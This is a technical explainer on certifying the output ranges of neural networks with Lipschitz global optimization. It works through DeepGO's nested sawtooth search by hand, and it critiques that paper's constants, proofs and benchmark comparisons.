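# Lipschitz global optimization over input regions for neural network reachability

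## The output range problem and how a Lipschitz constant bounds it

Lipschitz global optimization is a family of methods for finding the lowest or highest value of a function over a region, with proof, from a finite number of evaluations. The methods require a limit, known in advance, on how fast the function's value can change, called a Lipschitz constant. Since 2018 researchers have applied them to neural networks, usually to determine whether any input in some region can push the output past a safe limit. Testing can show that a network is unsafe by finding one such input, but it cannot show that the network is safe, because it leaves the inputs between the tests unchecked. A Lipschitz constant covers those inputs too by limiting how much the output can change between neighbouring tests.

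### Networks, boxes and the reachable range

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a second vector (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to every entry. The last layer often has no activation. A very common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero: ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). After training, the weights no longer change, and the network is an ordinary function from n inputs to m outputs. A very small one will serve as the example here:

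f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x), for x between 0 and 1.

The network has one input, two hidden units and one output. At most one hidden unit is positive at any x, so the sum of their outputs equals |2x − 1|, which falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.5 and rises back to 1 at x = 1.

The input region is usually a box, with one interval for each input. A box can contain all the images that differ from a given photograph by at most 0.01 in each pixel, or all the states of a vehicle within stated limits of speed and position. The analyst then chooses a single number w(x) that depends on the network's outputs, such as one output or the difference between two. The reachable range is the interval between the lowest and highest values that w takes over the box. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) pose the problem in this form in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*,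 which introduced the verifier DeepGO. They add that w takes every value between the two ends somewhere in the box, since it is continuous.

Safety questions reduce to finding one end of this range. Suppose a classifier gives an image the label j, and let w be the score of label j minus the highest score of any other label. If the minimum of w over the box is positive, every image in the box gets the label j. If it is negative, some image gets a different label. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) extends this method to any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs. A requirement that some weighted sum of the outputs exceed b becomes one more linear layer, which computes the sum minus b. Requirements joined by "or" become a maximum, those joined by "and" become a minimum, and layers can compute both. The resulting network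 has one output, and the combined requirement holds over the whole box if the minimum of that output is positive. In the paper's example, a network has two inputs between −2 and 2 and an output y that equals −|x₁ + x₂|, and the claim is that y > −5. The lowest value of y is −4, so y + 5 has a minimum of 1 and the claim holds.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) still uses this form, stating the task as F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, where F may combine a network with a model of the system it controls. The paper is a tutorial on a leading verifier that uses a different kind of bound.

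### The Lipschitz constant of a network

A number K is a Lipschitz constant of w on a region if

|w(x) − w(y)| ≤ K · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y in it, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them (Euclidean distance, unless stated otherwise). The smallest such K is the best constant. On a box, the best constant of a differentiable function is the greatest length its gradient reaches, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out in their review of the field. A ReLU network has kinks where no gradient exists, but there the slopes on either side do the same job. The V has slopes −2 and 2, so its best constant is 2.

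For a network of useful size nobody can simply read off the best constant. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two layers. A valid constant, on the other hand, is cheap, and it comes from the way constants combine. If g has constant K₁ and h has constant K₂, then

‖h(g(x)) − h(g(y))‖ ≤ K₂ · ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ K₂ · K₁ · ‖x − y‖,

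so the constants of successive steps multiply. In a linear step x → Wx + b the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another, and what remains is W(x − y). The length of that vector is at most ‖W‖ · ‖x − y‖, where ‖W‖, the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch any vector (its largest singular value). ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. A ReLU network with L layers therefore has the constant

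K = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖.

This is the norm-product bound, the simplest certified constant (one proved from the weights). Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call it arguably the most popular bound for large networks, since each norm can be computed with a short iteration. The function w contributes its own factor, which is 1 when w selects one output and √2 when w is the difference between two scores.

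Other activations contribute different factors. Luo and colleagues give 1 for the hyperbolic tangent and 1/4 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Ruan and colleagues had used 1/2 for the sigmoid, which is valid but twice as large as necessary. Over five sigmoid layers, it makes the bound 32 times as large as 1/4 would. Attention layers, the main component of language models, in general have no constant that holds for all inputs, because their sensitivity grows with the size of the input. They do have a local constant on a bounded region.

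For the example network, the first weight matrix is the column (2, −2), with norm √8, and the second is the row (1, 1), with norm √2. The product is √16 = 4, twice the best constant. Syed and Hu explain that such slack arises because the product bound holds for every activation with constant 1 and does not use the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. Replacing ReLU in the example with the absolute value, which also has constant 1, gives 2|2x − 1|, whose best constant is exactly 4, so no bound that holds for every such activation can be below 4 for these weights.

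Tighter methods use the slopes. LipSDP, which Syed and Hu take as their reference point, finds the constant by semidefinite programming (optimization over matrices). It gives the exact answer for this network, 2, but becomes too slow for very large networks. ECLipsE-Fast, a recursion that needs no semidefinite programming solver, gives √8, or about 2.83. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compares several formulas that need only the weights and finds the norm product the loosest.

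### Branch and bound

Evaluating w at any point gives an upper bound on its minimum, since the minimum cannot exceed a value that w takes. A useful lower bound is harder to find, because the bound computed over a large box is usually too low. Branch and bound, which dates back to 1960, improves the lower bound by dividing the region into smaller boxes. In Bunel and colleagues' version for networks, the program keeps a list of boxes, initially containing only the whole region, and repeats four steps.

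1. Split: take a box from the list and cut it into smaller ones.
2. Bound: for each new box, compute a lower bound on w, evaluate w at some point inside, and keep the best (lowest) value found so far.
3. Prune: discard every box whose lower bound exceeds the best value found, because the minimum cannot be there.
4. Stop: the lowest bound among the remaining boxes is a proved lower bound for the whole region. Subtract it from the best value found, and finish if this gap is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε.

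The scheme works whether the lower bounds come from a Lipschitz constant or from intervals passed through the layers. *Closing the Loop* (2026) also distinguishes splitting the input region from splitting on whether a particular ReLU unit is on or off. Verifiers that use a Lipschitz bound split the input region, because the bound tightens as the distances inside a box shrink.

A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. The soundness of branch and bound depends only on step 2. If every lower bound lies below w on its box, pruning can never discard the minimum, however loose the bounds are. Loose bounds do leave more boxes on the list, so the program has to do more splitting.

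The tolerance ε affects the verdict as well as the running time. When the search stops, the true minimum lies between the proved lower bound and the best value found, which differ by at most ε. If the lower bound is positive, the property holds. If the best value found is zero or negative, the input that produced it is a counterexample. If the lower bound is zero or negative but the best value is positive, the true minimum is within ε of zero, and the program must either return "unknown" or continue with a smaller ε. A program that reported "safe" in this case because the best value was positive would be unsound, though by at most ε. Ruan and colleagues compare the computed end of the range with zero and put the error of the resulting safety decision at 2ε.

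It also matters whether a reported range may be too wide or too narrow. Ruan and colleagues' definition limits only how far the interval may extend beyond the true range, so a single point inside the range would satisfy it. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by requiring each reported endpoint to lie within ε of the true one. Even then, the reported interval may miss a strip of width up to ε at each end. A proof therefore needs to use the proved lower bound on the minimum and the proved upper bound on the maximum as the ends of the interval.

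When only the safety question matters, the program doesn't need to close the gap. Bunel and colleagues start the best value at 0, so the program immediately discards every box with a positive lower bound. The search ends when the list is empty or the program finds a counterexample while evaluating the network.

### The sawtooth bound of Piyavskii and Shubert

For a function of one input, the Lipschitz constant and the sampled values give a lower bound that is as tight as that information allows. Piyavskii (1972), in *A certain algorithm for seeking the absolute extremum of a function*, and Bruno Shubert independently built a search on this bound in the same year. *Extension of Piyavskii's Algorithm to Continuous Global Optimization* (Vanderbei, 1997) traces the method to a 1967 paper by Piyavskii and states it for a maximum. Negating the function gives the version for a minimum.

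Suppose the program has evaluated w at a point y. The Lipschitz condition then says that w(x) ≥ w(y) − K|x − y| for every x, which confines the graph of w to the region above an upside-down V with its tip at the evaluated point. Now take two neighbouring evaluated points a < b. Between them w lies above a line that descends from a with slope −K and above another that descends from b towards the left:

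w(x) ≥ w(a) − K(x − a) and w(x) ≥ w(b) − K(b − x).

The larger of the two is lowest where the lines cross. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for x gives the crossing point p, and putting p back into either line gives its height z:

p = (a + b)/2 − (w(b) − w(a))/(2K)

z = (w(a) + w(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2

These lines form a sawtooth over all the evaluated points, and the lowest z among the intervals is a proven lower bound on w. The method first evaluates w at both ends of the input interval. It then repeatedly evaluates w at the p with the lowest z, which replaces one tooth with two shallower ones. It stops when the smallest value of w found is at most ε above the lowest z. This is in effect branch and bound, where the boxes are intervals and each interval is split at its p.

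No tighter bound is possible with the same information. The sawtooth function has Lipschitz constant K and agrees with w at every evaluated point, so w could be the sawtooth function. Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization*, make the same observation for any number of inputs, with cones in place of the lines. They also show that the search needs a known constant. If the slope has no limit, there could always be a tall, narrow spike between the evaluated points, so no stopping rule is safe. A constant guessed from samples has the same problem.

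The two formulas imply that the search ends. Together they give K(p − a) = w(a) − z. While the search continues, the lowest z is more than ε below the best value found, so it is also more than ε below w(a). Therefore p is more than ε/K away from a and, by the same argument, from b. An interval of length D has room for fewer than KD/ε + 1 points spaced this far apart. This limit is proportional to K, so a looser constant allows a longer search.

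### The example by hand

The function w(x) = |2x − 1| on the interval from 0 to 1 has smallest Lipschitz constant K = 2. It equals 1 at both ends, so the formulas put the crossing point at p = 0.5 and its height at z = 1 − 1 = 0. These two evaluations prove that w never falls below 0. A third evaluation, at 0.5, returns 0, so the minimum is exactly 0. The same three points also determine the maximum. Lines rising from (0.5, 0) with slope 2 in both directions reach 1 at the ends of the interval, so w never exceeds 1 and the reachable range is exactly the interval from 0 to 1.

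Now let the program use K = 4, the norm product. After the two ends, z = 1 − 2 = −1. The third evaluation is again at 0.5 and finds the value 0, which is in fact the minimum, but the program cannot yet prove it. Between 0 and 0.5 the new height is z = (1 + 0)/2 − 4 · 0.5/2 = −0.5, at p = 0.375, and the right half mirrors this at 0.625. Evaluating at 0.375 gives 0.25 and raises both new teeth on the left to −0.125. The lower bound for the whole interval stays at −0.5 all the same, because the mirror tooth on the right is still there, and only the fifth evaluation, at 0.625, brings it up to −0.125. (Ruan and colleagues' convergence proof has the bound rise strictly at every step. A tie like this one can hold it level for a while, though convergence does not suffer.)

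| Evaluations | Best value found | Lower bound, K = 2 | Lower bound, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 (gap closed) | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | | −0.125 |
| 9 | 0 | | −0.03125 |
| 13 | 0 | | −0.0078125 |

With K = 4, every four evaluations after the fifth divide the gap by four. The gap never reaches zero, so the search ends only if a tolerance is set. For a tolerance of ε = 0.01, it takes 13 evaluations, compared with 3 for the best constant.

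Every number in the last column is nevertheless a true lower bound, so a valid but loose constant can require more evaluations but doesn't affect correctness. If the output must stay above −0.3, the search with K = 2 proves that it does after two evaluations, and the search with K = 4 proves it after five. If the output must stay above 0, both searches find the counterexample at x = 0.5 on the third evaluation.

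The number of evaluations needed depends on the shape of the function, and the V is an easy case. A function that is 0 everywhere on the same interval needs 129 evaluations at ε = 0.01 with K = 2 and 257 with K = 4. The first evaluation finds the minimum, but the program has to sample the whole interval finely enough to exclude a hidden dip. For one input, Hansen, Jaumard and Lu showed in 1991 that the number of evaluations is at most proportional to the integral of 1/(w(x) − min w + ε) over the interval. At ε = 0.01 the integral is about 4.6 for the V and 100 for the flat function. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) extends the formula to several inputs, where the number of evaluations can grow steeply with the number of inputs. It also proves that, up to a logarithmic factor, no method that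 certifies its answer can do better when K exceeds the best constant, even one designed with full knowledge of the function. Such a method still needs the evaluations because its proof has to hold for every function with constant K that fits the values seen.

Choosing the evaluation points more cleverly gains little. In *On the Number of Iterations of Piyavskii's Global Optimization Algorithm*, Hansen, Jaumard and Lu compared the method with the best possible one for the same function and constant. If the best possible method needs n steps to bring its bound within ε of the true optimum, Piyavskii's needs at most 2n + 1. A smaller valid constant can save far more; for the V, it cuts the number of evaluations from 13 to 3.

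## DeepGO: nested one-dimensional search over a few inputs

The sawtooth search handles one input, but a controller or an image classifier has several. DeepGO extends it by nesting searches, so that each evaluation in the search over the first input is a full search over the second, and so on down to the last. Ruan and colleagues published DeepGO in 2018, and several later verifiers start from the same idea. DeepAgn applies it to networks whose weights are unavailable, and DeepNNC applies it to networks inside a control loop. ReachLipBnB splits the input region into smaller boxes instead of nesting searches, and computes its Lipschitz constant from the weights. GeoRobust searches over the rotation and shift of an image rather than over its pixels.

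### Range, safety and robustness

DeepGO computes both ends of the reachable range for a chosen function of the outputs, such as the probability or score of one class.

Ruan and colleagues define safety using the label j that the network gives to the original image. They subtract j's output from every label's output and call the box safe if the largest difference never exceeds 0. The comparison includes j itself, so the largest difference is never negative, and on a safe box it is 0 everywhere. A Lipschitz upper bound on such a flat function stays slightly above 0 after any finite number of evaluations, so a sound program could never confirm that the box is safe. Leaving j out of the comparison solves this, because the largest difference is then negative wherever j's output is clearly the largest.

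Ruan and colleagues also compare networks by the length of the range, which they call the reachability diameter, and take a smaller diameter to mean a more robust network. In the published version of the paper, unlike the long one, they require each end of the reported range to lie within the tolerance ε of the true end. A computed diameter can then be wrong by up to 2ε, and the difference between two diameters by up to 4ε. At ε = 0.05, the value in their image experiments, two networks whose computed diameters differ by less than 0.2 could be ranked in the wrong order.

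### Checking the layer constants

DeepGO needs a Lipschitz constant for every layer, and two of the constants in the paper need correcting. One is the sigmoid's, given as 1/2, which is larger than necessary. In the published version, the proof derives the correct value of 1/4 from the slope s(1 − s), where s is the sigmoid's output, but the theorem still states 1/2.

The error in the softmax constant is more serious. Softmax turns a list of scores x₁, …, xₙ into probabilities pᵢ = exp(xᵢ)/Σ exp(xₖ). Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, gives the standard derivatives: pᵢ changes at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) with its own score and at the rate −pᵢpⱼ with another score xⱼ. Ruan and colleagues write the same expressions with the scores in place of the probabilities, and obtain the constant

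sup (|xᵢ| + |xᵢxⱼ|).

For two scores that both lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.11. When the scores are equal, both probabilities are 1/2, and the gradient of the first probability is (1/4, −1/4), with length about 0.35. The formula's value is about a third of that, so a sawtooth drawn with it could rise above the function it should bound. For large scores, the formula's value is too large. A score of 13.4, which occurs in the image experiments, gives a constant above 190. With probabilities in place of scores, the formula would be valid but loose, since it can approach 2.

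Nair proves that 1/2 is a valid Lipschitz constant for softmax. The absolute values in row i of the matrix of derivatives add up to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/2. The matrix is symmetric, so the same limit holds for its columns. The spectral norm cannot exceed the geometric mean of the largest row sum and the largest column sum, so it is also at most 1/2. No smaller constant works for all scores. With two scores at 0 and eight at −20, Nair finds a small step that changes the output by 0.49999995 times the step's length.

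The softmax formula probably had no effect on DeepGO's published results. In the code's README, Ruan and colleagues say they set the Lipschitz constant before the search in the two-input experiments, where the networks have a single numerical output, and estimated it during the search in the image experiments.

### The nested search on two inputs

A direct extension of the sawtooth to several inputs places a cone under every evaluated point. The next evaluation should go to the lowest point of the surface that the cones form, and finding that point is difficult in itself. Bouttier and colleagues relate it to computing a Voronoi diagram, a division of space according to the nearest of a set of points, whose cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Nesting avoids cones altogether by rewriting the minimum over a box as a minimum of minima:

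min w(x₁, x₂) = min over x₁ of φ(x₁), where φ(x₁) = min over x₂ of w(x₁, x₂).

For two inputs the program works as follows.

1. Choose a value of x₁: first the two ends of its interval, then the crossing point under the lowest tooth.
2. Hold x₁ fixed and run a sawtooth search over x₂ until its gap falls to the inner tolerance.
3. Use the minimum found as the value of φ at x₁, and redraw the sawtooth for φ.
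4. Stop when the gap of this outer sawtooth falls to the outer tolerance.

With three inputs, the search in step 2 is a nested search over x₂ and x₃. A second run, on −w, finds the maximum.

A network with four hidden units shows where the evaluations go. Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let

w(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

This equals |x₁ − x₂| + |x₁ + x₂ − 1|, which is the larger of |2x₁ − 1| and |2x₂ − 1|. Its graph is an upside-down pyramid with its lowest point, 0, at the centre of the square. The smallest valid Lipschitz constant is 2. For a given x₁, the lowest value over x₂ is |2x₁ − 1|, so φ is the same V-shaped function as in the one-input example.

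The outer search therefore needs only three values of x₁. With K = 2 and an inner tolerance of 0.01, the inner searches go like this:

| x₁ | Shape of w as x₂ varies | Evaluations | Best value found | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant at 1 | 129 | 1 | 0.9922 |
| 1 | Constant at 1 | 129 | 1 | 0.9922 |
| 0.5 | V with its tip at x₂ = 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 261 evaluations, 258 go to two edges of the square where w is far from its minimum. A sawtooth search needs the most evaluations when the function is flat, as w is on these edges, and the outer search needs an accurate value there before it can continue. Much less accuracy would often be enough. For example, ten evaluations can prove that w stays above −0.3. Five on each edge show that φ is at least 0.75 at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, so the outer tooth has height 0.75 − 2 · 1/2 = −0.25.

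### Why the inner minimum keeps the same constant

The outer search is valid only if φ has a known Lipschitz constant. Ruan and colleagues use a constant for the outer problem without deriving it, but the derivation is short. Take two values a and b of the first input, and let y be a value of the second at which w(b, y) is lowest. Then

φ(a) ≤ w(a, y) ≤ w(b, y) + K|a − b| = φ(b) + K|a − b|.

The first step holds because φ(a) is the minimum over all values of the second input, including y. The second applies the Lipschitz condition for w to two points that differ only in the first input. Exchanging a and b gives the opposite inequality, so |φ(a) − φ(b)| ≤ K|a − b|, and φ is Lipschitz with the same constant K as w. The minimum therefore varies continuously with x₁, even if the best value of x₂ jumps. With more inputs, the same argument applies at each level.

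The proof relies on y being an allowed value for both a and b, which is always true in a box. In a region with slanted sides, the interval for x₂ depends on x₁, so φ can change faster than K.

### How the tolerances add up

Each inner search ends with a small gap, so the outer search works with values of φ that Ruan and colleagues allow to be wrong by up to ε_y in either direction. The height of a tooth is the average of two such values minus K times half the distance between the points where they were computed, so it too is wrong by at most ε_y. The outer search stops with its own gap of up to ε_x, which puts the computed minimum within ε_x + ε_y of the true one. Each further input adds another term. With n inputs and the same tolerance ε at every level, the error can reach nε.

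A program can avoid this sum by keeping both the proved lower bound and the best value found from each inner search. It draws the outer teeth from the lower bounds and uses the lowest value found as its upper bound. The gap at the outermost level then includes the whole error. In the pyramid example, the outer teeth reach down to (0.9922 + 0)/2 − 0.5, or about −0.004, and the best value is 0, so the minimum lies between −0.004 and 0. The inner tolerance has to be smaller than the outer one, or the outer gap may never shrink to the outer tolerance.

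Inexact values need not make the outer search much longer. Bouttier and colleagues found that the number of evaluations needed to reach precision ε grows at the same rate as with exact values, provided the error in each value has a known bound that is at most of the order of ε.

### The adaptive variant

Gergel, Grishagin and Gergel (2015), in *Adaptive nested optimization scheme for multidimensional global search*, identify several faults in strict nesting. Each one-dimensional search uses no information from the others. The user has to set the inner precision in advance. If it is too coarse, the whole computation has to be restarted, and if it is too fine, most of the work is wasted, as on the edges of the pyramid. A run that stops early may have examined only part of the box.

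Their variant keeps all the one-dimensional searches open at once and repeats four steps.

1. Score every interval between neighbouring evaluated points in every open search, and select the interval with the highest score.
2. Place a new point in it with the crossing-point formula.
3. If the selected search is over the last input, evaluate w there. Otherwise open a new search over the next input, and continue down to the last input, where a single evaluation of w gives the new search its first value.
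4. Pass the result upwards: if the lowest value in a search has fallen, update the corresponding value in the search above it.

For an interval of length d with the values u and v at its ends, the score is

R = m·d + (u − v)²/(m·d) − 2(u + v),

where m is an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. (Intervals that touch the edge of the box have a slightly different formula.) Long intervals and low values both raise the score, so the program returns to an unfinished search only when it looks promising. If u = v, the score is −4 times the height of a tooth drawn with slope m/2. This explains why Gergel and colleagues' convergence theorem requires m to be more than twice the true constant.

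On one two-input test function with many local minima, the adaptive scheme used 257 evaluations and strict nesting used 1,139. The advantage was smaller over a set of 100 such functions. The adaptive scheme had solved all of them after 700 evaluations and strict nesting after 1,100, but after 100 evaluations strict nesting had solved 61 and the adaptive scheme 51. On 100 harder functions of five inputs, strict nesting did much worse than the adaptive scheme.

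"Solved" in these tests means that the program found a point within 0.01 of the true minimiser, but a verifier needs a proved lower bound on the minimum. The adaptive scheme passes upwards the lowest values found so far, which may lie above the true inner minimum, so a tooth drawn from them may be too high. The convergence theorem states that the evaluated points of an endless run accumulate at the minimiser if m is large enough and the provisional values near the minimiser are accurate enough. It gives no lower bound after a finite number of steps. A program with a certified constant could obtain one by passing the proved lower bounds upwards as well. Ruan and colleagues present the adaptive scheme as a way to speed up DeepGO, but do not report whether their experiments used it or strict nesting.

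### The convergence proof

Ruan and colleagues give a two-step proof that the one-input search converges, but each step has a gap. They first show that the lower bounds rise and never exceed the minimum of w, and conclude that the bounds converge to that minimum. The bounds do converge, but their limit may be below the minimum. They then argue that the best value found converges because the program keeps adding points, so that the evaluated points eventually fill the interval.

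The points do not fill the interval, and a good search should not make them do so. Consider again the V-shaped function |2x − 1| with the loose constant K = 4. By the ninth evaluation the program has evaluated the ends, the middle and, among others, the point 0.28125, where the function equals 0.4375. The tooth between 0 and 0.28125 has the height

(1 + 0.4375)/2 − 4 · 0.28125/2 ≈ 0.156.

This is above 0, the value already found at the middle. The lowest tooth never rises above 0, so the program never places another point between 0 and 0.28125.

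The theorem itself is true. The spacing argument for the sawtooth search shows that, for every ε > 0, the gap between the lower bound and the best value found falls to ε after a finite number of evaluations. The minimum always lies between the two, so both converge to it.

This argument also covers the outer level of a nested search. It uses the identity K(p − a) = w(a) − z, which follows from the formulas for the crossing point p and the tooth height z whether or not the values are exact. Errors in the inner minima can therefore shift the result by the inner tolerance but cannot prevent the outer search from ending. All of this assumes a valid Lipschitz constant K that stays the same throughout the run.

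### Does the cost depend on the inputs and not the neurons?

Ruan and colleagues call the reachability problem NP-complete in the number of inputs that change, and contrast this with solvers whose complexity depends on the number of hidden neurons. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any of them.

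To show that the problem is in NP, Ruan and colleagues guess which inputs have to change and in what order, then run the one-dimensional search on these inputs one after another. This fails on the pyramid. Starting from the corner (0, 0), w = 1 for every value of x₂, so the search over x₂ finds no improvement. The same happens with x₁, and both searches end at 1, although the minimum is 0. Nesting the searches finds the minimum, but their evaluation counts multiply, and the total is no longer polynomial in the number of inputs.

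The other half, a proof that the problem is at least as hard as any in NP, holds after a correction. It translates 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part clauses, into a network with one input per variable, positive for true and negative for false. Each clause has a hidden unit that is positive exactly when some part of the clause is true, and w is minus the smallest of these units' values. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the formula is satisfiable if and only if w cannot reach 0, but w is 0 for every formula when all inputs are 0. The formula is instead satisfiable if and only if w is negative for some input. For inputs between −1 and 1, the minimum of w is −1 or lower if the formula is satisfiable, and 0 if it is not.

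The corrected reduction shows that steep growth with the number of inputs is not specific to nested search. Any method that could find the minimum of every network to within, say, 0.1 in time polynomial in the network's size and number of inputs could also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

Each evaluation runs the whole network, so larger networks take longer to evaluate. When K is computed from the weights, it also usually grows with depth, because the norm product gains a factor with every layer. For a given K, the worst-case number of evaluations does not depend on the number of neurons. Because DeepGO only evaluates the network, it places few conditions on the layers. This let Ruan and colleagues analyze sigmoid and softmax layers that the solvers they compared could not handle.

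### The two-input experiments

For the main speed comparison, Ruan and colleagues ran DeepGO on a laptop and compared it with two programs for ReLU networks, Reluplex and SHERLOCK, on six networks with two inputs and one output. Reluplex extends a linear programming solver with rules for ReLU units, and answers yes-or-no questions about the output. SHERLOCK alternates between following the gradient to a higher output and using a solver to check whether any input gives a still higher one. The solver represents each ReLU with a 0-or-1 variable, so the number of combinations grows with the number of neurons.

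| Network | Hidden layers × neurons per layer | DeepGO | SHERLOCK | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-0 | 1 × 100 | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s |
| N-1 | 1 × 200 | 1.0 s | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s |
| N-2 | 1 × 500 | 6.8 s | 17.8 s | over 1 hour |
| N-3 | 1 × 500 | 5.3 s | 7.6 s | over 1 hour |
| N-4 | 1 × 1000 | 1.8 s | 7 min 57.8 s | over 1 hour |
| N-5 | 6 × 250 | 15.1 s | 9 min 48.4 s | over 1 hour |

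The DeepGO times are new measurements. The others come from *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017), which introduced SHERLOCK. The two sets of times were measured under conditions that differ in several ways.

Ruan and colleagues used different networks from Dutta and colleagues, training six of their own on data from the earlier benchmark functions. Their inputs ranged from 0 to 10, while Dutta and colleagues used −1 to 1, a square with one twenty-fifth of the area. SHERLOCK worked to a tolerance of 0.001. Ruan and colleagues give a tolerance of 0.01, which Dutta and colleagues used only for Reluplex. Dutta and colleagues had to query Reluplex repeatedly with ever smaller intervals to get an output range from it.

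The hardware also differed. Dutta and colleagues measured the copied times on a MacBook Pro with 3 cores and 8 GB of memory, half the memory of the DeepGO laptop. Ruan and colleagues mistakenly attribute these times to a 23-core workstation much more powerful than their laptop. Dutta and colleagues used that workstation for a different experiment, on random networks.

Ruan and colleagues report a 36-fold speedup over SHERLOCK and a nearly 100-fold speedup over Reluplex. The SHERLOCK figure is a ratio of average times, which the two largest networks dominate. On the four smaller networks, DeepGO is about 1.4 to 4.8 times faster. The Reluplex figure divides Reluplex's average time on the two networks it finished by DeepGO's average on all six. Given the other differences, the table supports only the conclusion that DeepGO can bound networks with two inputs and up to 1,500 neurons in seconds.

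DeepGO's running time did not consistently increase with the number of neurons. The network with 1,000 neurons took less time than either network with 500, and the deepest network took the longest. These results agree with the claim about running time, although testing six networks trained on different functions is not enough to separate the effect of size from that of shape.

Solver times do not simply follow the neuron count either. In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, a later version of the SHERLOCK paper, Dutta, Jha and colleagues bounded the output of a network with three inputs, 127 layers and 6,845 neurons in under three minutes of processor time, with a tolerance of 0.05. The first gradient search had already reached the maximum, which the solver confirmed at once. A network with 3,822 neurons took more than 72 hours of processor time with the same multicore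 setting.

Ruan and colleagues also compare DeepGO with other solvers on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision avoidance networks with five inputs and about 300 hidden neurons each. They report a running time on the order of 10² for DeepGO, similar to a branch-and-bound method by Bunel and colleagues, compared with 10³ for two other solvers and 10⁴ to 10⁶ for Reluplex. The competitors' times again come from an earlier paper and a different computer. The claim is hard to assess because the paper doesn't list the properties checked or give the Lipschitz constant, tolerance or individual times for DeepGO.

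### Eight pixels of a digit

The image experiments use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. Ruan and colleagues trained seven convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The networks had 5 to 19 layers and classified 95% to 99% of the test images correctly. The researchers picked 20 images at random, two for each digit, and chose four groups of eight pixels by hand. In each analysis, the eight pixels could take any value from black to white while the rest of the image stayed fixed. This gave 560 analyses, one for each combination of network, image and pixel group, all with ε = 0.05.

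In the paper's main example, the shallowest network gives the correct class a probability of 99.95% for an image of a 0. DeepGO reports that this probability ranges from 74.36% to 99.98% over all settings of one pixel group. If the lower end is right, no other class can exceed 25.64%, so the label never changes. The score before softmax ranges from 7.007 to 13.403.

None of the seven networks was safe in every case. The sixth had the largest share of safe images, and the first three had smaller shares. Two of the pixel groups were easier to exploit than the others across the networks. For one image of a 9, the fourth and sixth networks kept the correct label, while the other five could be made to misclassify it as an 8. The range was 94.2% to 100% for the fourth network and 1.8% to 100% for the seventh.

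The "unsafe" results are reliable because DeepGO produces an image with the wrong label, which anyone can confirm by running the network once. The "safe" results depend on the lower bound, which DeepGO calculated in these runs using a constant estimated from sampled slopes. If that estimate was too small, the true minimum may lie below the reported range, so the paper's word "guaranteed" is too strong for these cases.

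Ruan and colleagues do not state whether the tolerance of 0.05 applies to the whole search or to each of its eight levels. If it applies to the whole search, the probability in the main example stays above 69%, and the label is still safe. If it applies to each level, the errors could add up to 0.4, and the minimum would fall to about 34%, which is too low to rule out another label. The fourth network's range for the 9 would show that the label is safe in either case, since 94.2% minus 40 points is still more than half.

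Neither version of the paper reports running times for the eight-pixel searches or whether the program limited the number of iterations. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether the searches ran until their gaps closed. The number of network evaluations multiplies with each level of nesting, so even with only ten evaluations per one-dimensional search, strict nesting would need 10⁸ evaluations for each end of each range. The adaptive scheme could reduce that number.

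## DeepAgn and DeepNNC: searching with a constant estimated from samples

In DeepGO's image experiments, the program estimated the Lipschitz constant from values it had already computed. Zhang and colleagues made this the default in DeepAgn, and the same group's DeepNNC does the same for networks inside a control loop. Estimating the constant lets nested search run on systems that have no useful certified constant. If the estimate is too small, however, the sawtooth can rise above the function, and the reported range can leave out values that the network takes.

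### The safety-factor rule

Suppose a one-dimensional search has evaluated w at the points x₀ < x₁ < … < x_k. DeepAgn then sets

K = r · max |w(xᵢ) − w(xᵢ₋₁)| / (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁),

where the maximum runs over all pairs of neighbouring points and r is a safety factor greater than 1. The program updates K as the search goes on and redraws the teeth with the new slope. It needs the safety factor because the slope between two evaluated points can never exceed the best constant and usually falls short of it.

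The rule works well once the program has sampled a steep part of the function. On the V-shaped function |2x − 1|, the values at 0 and 0.5 give a slope of 2. With r = 1.1, K is 2.2, which is 10% above the best constant of 2 and much closer to it than the norm product of 4.

### Networks and control loops as black boxes

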